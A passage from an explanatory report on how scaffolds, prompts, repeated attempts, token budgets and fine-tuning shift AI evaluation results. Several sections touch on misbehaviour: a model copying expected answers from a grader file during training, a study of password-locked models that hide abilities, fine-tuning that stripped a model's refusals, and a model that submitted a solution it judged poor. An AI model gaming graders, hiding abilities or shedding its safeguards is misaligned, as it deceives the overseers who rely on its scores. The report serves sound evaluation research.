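METR's February 2026 comparison found no sign of such large effects. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

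Transcripts suggested some reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI built these products for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, judged its solution to be poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may have been too focused on completing its list.

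METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex had some flaws, and GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI tuned for this kind of work, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did. A limited token budget probably doesn't explain the result, since giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed it. The comparison doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because METR did not test either model without a competent scaffold.

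### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out his predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. He tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each:

- ReAct is the simple loop described earlier.
- The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives these three jobs to separate roles, and the rater can send work back.
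- The plan-then-execute scaffold has the model write a full plan without any tools, then start afresh and carry it out.

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a gap of 28 points. This figure excludes runs affected by a software fault on Anthropic's side. Counting those runs as failures shrinks the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only six points.

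Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. This was roughly true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest Anthropic model, gained the most. On those harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct only for the Anthropic models. For GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

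The plan-then-execute scaffold had opposite effects on two of the models. Gemini reached 86% with it on the harder questions, the best result in the study, and at the lowest cost per correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, got only 22.6% of the easier questions right with the same scaffold, 23 points below its own best. A developer who copied the scaffold for a model like Haiku based only on Gemini's result would have made the model perform much worse.

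ReAct also had slightly different tools from the other two scaffolds in this study. It had a browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor. Part of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools. The difference between the other two scaffolds is clearer evidence about structure because they had the same tools.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games mentioned above, produced one of the clearest cases of a harness changing a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games in its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts the record when it gets long.

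In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI examined runs of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out each game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

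Retaining context improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less than that Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The adapter gives Astra similar conditions, so it may be more accurate to say that the Standard harness limits the model's performance than that the adapter makes it more capable. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

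Comparing a new model's score in a stronger harness with an older model's score in a weaker one exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which its own coverage had also included, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was far better than Sol in the same harness, and switching to a different harness added another 37 points.

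Models from other developers may also show large gains on these games. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's test of its own product, so it deserves much less weight than ARC Prize's figures.

### Why the results differ

A scaffold's measured gain is larger when the baseline is weaker. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds it had already refined, and found no gain. ARC Prize's Standard harness is minimal by design, and Booz Allen compared its harness with no supporting software. In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues began with a deliberately bare harness that didn't retry failed tool calls or compress the record. They added these features for a second harness, then added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and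 a way to return to an earlier state for a third. Across the three harnesses, the scores of three models on 100 software tasks varied by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within a harness changed scores by only 2.5 to 5 points.

The choice of models also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues picked three with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for the models to differ. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability. In a study that compared a weak model with a strong one, the choice of model would explain more of the variation. Bandel and colleagues, cited in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), compared five models and five agent designs across six benchmarks and found that the model explained more of the variation than the design did.

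Differences between good harnesses can be small. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Kimi models on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's own harness, and in the open-source OpenCode. No model's best score from three attempts varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the models' ranking stayed the same. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, found that the choice among three open-source harnesses affected quality modestly but running time substantially.

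But a harness that works well for one model can work poorly for another. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks that two models solved in Li and colleagues' tests.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| The vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

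Claude solves five more tasks than GPT in OpenHands but 19 fewer in PI, where it solves only half as many as GPT. PI's lack of a time limit hurts Claude more than GPT, which sets its own limits on more than half of its commands there. Each task counted only once, so small gaps in the table, such as Claude's lead in OpenHands, may be chance, but the gap in PI is harder to dismiss.

The best harness can also depend on the task. For four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, found that the effect of choosing Claude Code over Codex depended on the model and the field.

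Tuning a scaffold to a benchmark can produce a gain that disappears elsewhere. Developers can add a fix for each failure they find on a set of tasks, but some of these fixes will help only on those tasks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds in their data may be "overfit" in this way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a competition entry with a good deal of extra machinery, all of which was switched off in its top-scoring run. The entrant also reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

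A narrow design can still work very well on the job it was made for. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of software repair tasks in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, and 38.8% in Agentless, which takes it through a fixed sequence. The survey concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. But a fixed sequence for repairing bugs would be of little use in an agent for research or office work.

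### Training a model together with its scaffold

Developers can add the scaffolds described so far to a finished model, but they can also train a model inside a scaffold so that it learns to use that scaffold's tools and messages. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models in a text game about household chores. The sparse version of the scaffold gave the model only the result of its last action and one-line descriptions of the tools. The richest version also listed which tools would work at that moment and what the model was carrying, and it described the tools more fully.

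Models trained with the rich harness did better than models trained with the sparse one and given the rich one afterwards. They also coped better when Kim and colleagues renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five. Models trained with the sparse harness did drastically worse after that change, even though some had been nearly as good as the others before it. The setting is very favourable to the rich harness because the game supplies a perfect list of the tools that will work, which a real computer usually can't do.

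Another result suggests that the benefit depends on what the model already knows. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system for training models inside existing harnesses. Training the same model this way raised its score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, a harness from the model's own developer, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model may have already learned to work in Qwen Code but still had to learn the habits that Codex requires.

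Outsiders may gain less from copying a scaffold alone if leading companies develop their models and scaffolds together. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. They saw exceptionally high scores for this combination on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, but can't tell from their data whether joint training was the cause. They also point out that a stolen scaffold would then be less useful without its model, which has mattered in practice since the Claude Code scaffold leaked in March 2026.

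The evidence is mixed on whether current scaffolds give their own company's models an advantage. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT. METR found no advantage for either. A company's own scaffold may still be better for the interactive work it was designed for, which these automated tests don't measure.

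### When a copied scaffold helps

A copied scaffold part should help if it repairs a mistake that the new model makes and that the developer's existing scaffold doesn't already handle. Simple repairs are the most likely to meet this condition, because very different models can get stuck on a command that never ends or lose track of old decisions. In a controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, all three models improved each time the harness gained features. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, Gundlach and colleagues found that a scaffold built around debugging made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. Developers can share some of these repairs in a single sentence, such as "return an error when a command takes more than five minutes".

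A scaffold component won't help a developer who already has an equivalent or whose tasks never trigger it. Compaction, for example, makes no difference to an agent that finishes its task within its context window. A small team with a basic agent loop could gain a lot from a published scaffold that would add nothing to a large company's products.

A scaffold is most likely to hurt performance when it replaces the model's own way of working. A plan written before the model has opened any files may be wrong, and a weaker model may follow it anyway. Instructions written to correct one model's habits can also mislead another. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that the software company LangChain tuned for one model and that scored lower with a different one. In the leaderboard data, Gundlach and colleagues found that about as many scaffold changes had mixed effects as helped all the models.

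Developers can still improve on the average result by running a copied scaffold on their own tasks, keeping the parts that help and discarding the rest. If testing takes little time and money, even a scaffold that fails with half of all models is worth trying, and a developer who reads about ten scaffolds may need only one to work.

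## Prompts, repeated attempts and selection

A developer can try a published prompt by pasting it in, whereas trying a published scaffold takes some engineering. A report that prints the prompt includes the whole method.

The simplest prompts help by supplying information. In the library example, "fix the fines" alone doesn't tell the model which fines are wrong, whether it may run commands, or whether anybody will answer its questions. A worked example shows the model what a good answer looks like, including its format and length. Asking the model to reason in steps changes how it reaches its answer. Models write one token at a time, and each token can depend on all earlier tokens, so a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next step.

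*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, using hand-written examples that spelled out the reasoning. The technique greatly improved arithmetic without further training, which showed that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Other researchers soon replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step".

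Those five words can still make a big difference to a model that tends to answer too soon. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, on school mathematics problems. The model solved 67.3% of them when it saw only the problem and 81.4% with the added phrase. In one problem about mixing drinks, it began by answering 16 litres, worked out the correct answer of 15 in its explanation, and then argued for 16 again.

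A prompt can also raise a score just by making the answer easier for the scoring program to find. Given one worked example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% when the program looked for the answer in a set format, and 86.9% when a second request asked the model to state only the final number. A developer whose scoring program already found the answers would gain nothing by copying a prompt that fixed this problem.

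### Models that already reason

Companies now train many models to reason before they answer, so prompting them to reason adds little. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it warned in its documentation that some familiar prompting techniques "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it", VentureBeat reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tells users of its reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step".

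Pushkin and colleagues found the same pattern in Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics. It solved 83.8% of the problems with no help and at most 74.2% when given hand-written worked examples. The researchers think that imitating the examples' style and format interfered with its problem-solving. The prompt "Let's think step by step" added only 2.3 points, compared with 14 for Llama. But these are small models from 2024 working on easy mathematics, so the result is only weak evidence about today's leading models.

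Studies of other models mostly agree. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) concludes that a good prompt for GPT-4o isn't necessarily good for GPT-5, because the extra structure can interfere with the stronger model's own reasoning. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found that in programming tests, structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes hurt its performance, but the newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from worked examples.

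Software can also search for better prompts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports average gains of only about 1% to 2% from such searches on two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *GFlowPO* (2026) reports a larger gain for GPT-4.1, from 71.2% to 77.5%, but on six tasks chosen because the model had room to improve. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), six search methods helped some of eight models, left others unchanged and made some worse. The study cost about $800, so a developer can often afford to run its own prompt search.

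Clever wording therefore seems to matter less than it did, although few of these tests cover the strongest models of 2026 or long agent tasks. Leaving information out of a prompt still matters, because a model cannot work out through reasoning alone which fines the library considers wrong. Prompts also remain important for base models, which have not had post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on such a model, found that worked examples with longer reasoning generally improved scores on a mathematics test. On harder problems, the examples could limit how long the models reasoned, so the developer dropped them and sampled many answers instead.

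### Prompts that help one model and harm another

A prompt that worked for one model may fail on another because the new model has a different weakness. In *RCCM*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave five small models 120 mathematics questions, asking once for full reasoning and once for terse notes. The terse prompt raised Phi-4 Mini Reasoning from 83 correct answers to 98 but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B from 88 to 56.

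Phi seems to have gained mainly because it stopped running out of tokens. In a follow-up on 60 of the questions, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, a similar prompt corrected 14 of Phi's answers. In 12 of those cases, Phi had previously hit the limit and now finished within it. On 60 new questions with twice the limit, the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A developer whose model already has plenty of tokens to finish its answers would have little reason to copy this prompt, and could check this by testing the prompt on its own tasks.

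### The arithmetic of trying again

Repeating a task is just as easy to copy. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* = 0.1 of success, pass@k for ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With *p* = 0.01, ten attempts give less than a 10% chance of at least one success, and an even chance requires 69 attempts.

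Evaluators don't know *p*, so they run the task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then ask how many of the possible groups of *k* runs contain at least one success. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, then C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those groups contain only failures. The estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

For example, if two of ten runs succeed and *k* is 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, because every group of *k* runs has the same probability of failing entirely, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the formula averages over all the groups.

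The simpler method of putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives about 67%, but its estimates are too low on average. The probability of at least one success rises more slowly as *p* grows, so an unlucky count lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it. Rudyk and colleagues trace the unbiased estimator to the paper that introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

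Both formulas apply to a single task, and real tasks differ in difficulty. Imagine two benchmarks on which a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts overall. On the first, every task has a 10% success rate, so ten attempts per task solve about 65% of the tasks. On the second, the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, so ten attempts per task still solve only 10%. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and average the results. A developer who knows only a benchmark's average score can't work out what ten attempts would achieve.

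### One long run or ten short ones

Attempts within a single run aren't independent, because the model can see what it has already tried. It may learn from its mistakes or keep giving the same wrong answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 submit up to 999 answers per run. A second model stopped the run after three equivalent answers in a row. When the models got no feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way.

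McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten separate runs that shared the same total budget. The table shows the average share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
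| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. Tasks that involve files and commands need longer runs before the model makes progress, so ten runs that each stop early add less. On TerminalBench, ten runs beat one only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens.

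The newer models generally gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run, although the test had only 12 tasks. A developer with a strong recent model might therefore get better results by letting it keep working than by restarting it, at least on long tasks.

### Choosing the right answer

The percentages above count a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. This is useful for measuring whether a model can produce a correct answer at all, but it may overstate how well the model would perform in practice, because a user who gets ten answers still has to find the correct one.

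Extra attempts produce a real gain if a program can check the answer. A developer can run each proposed repair of the library's software against a set of tests and keep the first one that passes. In many hacking exercises, the model has to recover a hidden string, so success is easy to detect. Computers can also easily check formal mathematical proofs.

Generating ten answers instead of one may not help without a way to check which are right. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being right, one picked at random from the ten is still right only 10% of the time. A selector that picks a right answer half the time when the ten include one would raise this to about 33%.

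A flawed check limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a developer keeps generating answers until a verifier, a program or model that judges them, approves one. If the verifier approves every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the probability that an approved answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If each attempt is correct with probability *p* = 0.1, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction *f* = 0.1 of wrong ones, an accepted answer has only a 53% chance of being correct, however many attempts the developer runs. Reducing *f* to 0.01 raises this to 92%. On a harder task, with *p* = 0.01, the same improved verifier gives only about 50%. Harder tasks need better verifiers because more of the attempts are wrong.

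Zhang and Zhang tested six prompts on 500 mathematics questions and counted how often at least one prompt gave the right answer. A perfect selector, which would have to know the right answers already, would have beaten the best single prompt by 10 to 26 points, depending on the model.

McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and nine without. Even the nine-point gain depends on somebody being able to pick out the correct submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of the loss on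 some benchmarks.

The verifier is therefore the part most worth copying. Any developer can run its model ten times, but building a reliable way to recognise the best answer may take months. METR needed thousands of human ratings for its agent that chose among eight actions. However, a verifier that consists only of a prompt to an ordinary model, such as a checklist for judging answers, is as easy to copy as any other prompt. A verifier can also select successful attempts for training data, so it may be useful long after the evaluation.

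### AISI's token limits

AISI has published the most detailed evidence on how much a larger inference budget helps in hacking tests. Its March 2026 report, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, describes experiments with Irregular, which runs its own private hacking evaluations. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so that models could keep working. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets.

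AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI deliberately understates what the models can do by using this limit and a simple scaffold. It does this to keep results comparable and to measure a time horizon at 80% success (METR's main measure uses 50%). Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

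AISI later estimated horizons at a larger budget in *More compute, more capability*. The leading models' horizon rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate should be treated cautiously because it seems to extend a fitted curve beyond the suite's longest task, which took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget.

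Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### What a developer learns from the curve

A developer can see from such a curve that longer runs may be worth paying for, and roughly how many tokens each improvement will take. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling helps equally, it adds a little over five points, but the first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes about 25 million.

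The developer also needs to decide when to stop each attempt. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a company that wants to solve as many tasks as possible for its money. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability may need a much larger budget.

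On some benchmarks, developers can save money because exceeding the usual token budget adds little to scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum of 16 million tokens and gained only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and may help less when feedback is weak.

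A published curve may not match another developer's model, particularly an older or weaker one. But a developer can measure its own curve fairly cheaply, because one set of long runs also shows which tasks the model would have solved with fewer tokens. AISI's runs averaged about $10 each at the 50-million-token limit. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks, the number of hacking exercises in the paper by McFadyen and colleagues, would cost about $3,550, not counting the work of building the tasks.

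## Fine-tuning recipes and training environments

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, while prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets leave them unchanged. The model therefore keeps the improvement in every later run. Fine-tuning is harder to copy than a prompt because the developer needs problems to train on, a way to grade attempts, a procedure for using the grades to improve the weights, and enough computing power. A fine-tuning recipe describes these four things.

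### Demonstrations and graded attempts

Training on demonstrations, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses recordings of the task done well. For the library's bug, a recording would contain the reasoning, commands and outputs of a successful repair. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write what the recording shows at each step. The recordings can come from human experts, from a stronger model (the teacher) whose failed runs the developer discards, or from successful runs made with a better scaffold.

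In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a grader scores them. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes the simplest version. The model makes several attempts at one problem, *a*₁ to *a*_G, and a verifier *V* gives each a reward *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

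A popular method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The simplest version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If three of ten attempts at the library's bug succeed, the average is 0.3, so each success counts for +0.7 and each failure for −0.3. If all ten fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from them. By the formula for repeated attempts in the last section, a model with a 30% success rate gets at least one success in about 97% of groups of ten, while a model with a 1% success rate gets one in fewer than 10%.

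Reinforcement learning works badly on problems that the model almost never solves. Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher got into, so a model that makes a mistake its teacher never made has no example of how to recover. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for combining the methods. Training on demonstrations gets the model to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning then lets it practise on its own mistakes. The second stage usually needs more computing power per problem because the model has to make many complete attempts.

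### Turning a test into a training environment

An automatically graded evaluation already contains most of what developers need for reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a training task as a prompt plus a grader. In its example, the model must fix a bug so that the program passes its tests, much as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect, which makes tools for training models, calls training environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing", since each combines a dataset, a harness and scoring rules.

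The library test has a prompt about wrong fines, a faulty program, a command line, and a script that checks fifty loans. To train a model on the test, a developer keeps all of these and sends the script's result to the training software as 1 if all fifty fines are right and 0 if they aren't. The software also has to restore the faulty program before every attempt and run many copies at once.

Training on one bug isn't enough, because the model would memorise the line that fixes it. The developer could write a generator that plants many kinds of bug. One version of the program might count the day of return twice, another might round the fines wrongly, and each would have different file and variable names. The developer would keep some kinds of bug out of training, then test the model on them to check whether it had learned to repair programs or only to recognise familiar faults.

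The grader needs more care in training than in testing. If the developer rewards the model for the share of fines that are right, the model could get almost the full reward without fixing the program. Few loans run past the end of February in a leap year, so the faulty program might already get 48 of the 50 right. Another problem arises if the model can open the file that contains the expected fines. Copying them in one run out of a hundred barely changes a test score, but in training that run is rewarded, so the model copies the answers a little more often and may end up doing so nearly every time.

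Developers already convert benchmarks in this way. Agarwal, a programmer who was learning reinforcement learning, ported OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark by loading its questions and answers, writing code to find the model's answer in its reply, and defining the rewards. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* describes a public collection that offers well-known benchmarks, such as the mathematics test AIME-25, alongside training environments. Developers can also use training environments as tests. *OpenSec* (2026) presents an environment for training agents to respond to break-ins and uses it to measure how often four frontier models raised false alarms.

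Tasks are the main shortage. According to the blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, benchmarks for agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises going from AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, to a training run with one command. But the company and NVIDIA built 2,500 new tasks to train one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which suggests that the benchmark's own tasks were too few. They report that the model's score on the public part of the benchmark rose from 34.0% to 57.7% after about 11 hours on 128 GPUs. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and training on tasks built to resemble a public test may improve the score on that test more than it improves ordinary office work.

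Reliable graders are also scarce. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that checking what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle to training than the model's raw ability. It also finds that developers typically release a research agent's model and training data, but no version of the reward that others can run. An evaluator who publishes a few hundred tasks with a grader that is hard to fool may therefore supply the part that other developers find hardest to build. Those developers can write a generator to produce more tasks and grade them the same way. A test that needs experts to read every answer is much less useful for training.

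### Uncovering abilities that prompts miss

Evaluators fine-tune models because a model may have an ability that no prompt brings out. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this on language models that the researchers had trained to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt. In some of the models, they hid the ability more thoroughly with circuit-breaking, a technique that interferes with the model's internal processing.

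The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password. They used prompting methods, such as showing the model worked examples or writing the first words of its answer. They also tried activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, and several forms of fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities that circuit-breaking had hidden. Combining techniques generally helped. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

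The difference between the two tasks may come from their length. A multiple-choice answer needs one correct letter, so a slight push towards the right answer can be enough, but a program needs hundreds of tokens that fit together. If length is the reason, evaluations that rely on prompts alone could badly understate what a model can do on long agent tasks.

These cases were artificial, though. The researchers knew the ability was there, and a model that hides an ability for its own reasons might resist fine-tuning better than one with a planted password. The experiment also showed only that fine-tuning can uncover a skill a model already has, which may take far less effort than teaching a new one.

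### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do both. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. They played this attacker themselves, using the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

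The first stage of fine-tuning removed nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its general ability. The second stage trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on security puzzles, with a command line and a browser.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It generally beat the open-weight models OpenAI compared it with, but did worse than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of early 2025, on every internal test except one, where it was one point ahead. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's relative strength.

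Training on security puzzles achieved very little. On the hardest set, the improvement was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Demonstrations from a forerunner of o3 and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts each added no more than four percentage points.

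The paper acknowledges possible gaps. The training dataset was fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and there were no examples of finding unknown flaws in real software. A better-equipped attacker might have done better, particularly with a stronger scaffold.

OpenAI published the design, the results and many of the data sources. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk of helping attackers, because they had shared only high-level details. Other developers can still learn where the gains came from. In biology, most came from removing refusals and from adding a browser, so a developer whose model already browses and doesn't refuse would have less to gain. Knowing what failed in cybersecurity could also save a developer from paying for a similar training run.

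### Training agents on security puzzles

University and company researchers have reported much larger gains from similar training, though with smaller models. Most use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player finds a weakness in a deliberately flawed program to recover a secret string, the flag. Because a script can check the flag, these puzzles suit training as well as testing.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced demonstrations without running any puzzles. They collected public write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved past puzzles. One language model played a competitor who hadn't seen the write-up, while another, which had read it, played the computer and made up a plausible response to each command. After training on 9,464 of these invented sessions, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 33.4% of the puzzles in three benchmarks, up from 22.0%.

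The same team then tried real puzzles. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes software that turned 658 archived puzzles into working environments in an average of half a second each, a task that can take an expert an hour by hand. Two open-weight models attempted the puzzles, sometimes with a write-up as a hint, and the team kept 486 successful runs as demonstrations. Training on these runs raised Qwen3-32B to 31.9%, almost as much as the Cyber-Zero sessions had, with about a twentieth of the data. About half of the newly solved puzzles came from a high-school set that makes up less than a third of the total, so the gain is weaker evidence of improvement on harder puzzles.

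In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on automatically generated code-breaking puzzles. They report that it solved 88% of unseen puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, up from 35% before training. The success rate during training rose from 10% to 30%. Part of the gain came from the model learning to run the programs it wrote. Before training, it often wrote a sensible program and then invented an answer instead of running it. The model also learned to give answers in the required format, which a larger model might have done without training. It also improved on two outside benchmarks, one of which included puzzles unrelated to cryptography.

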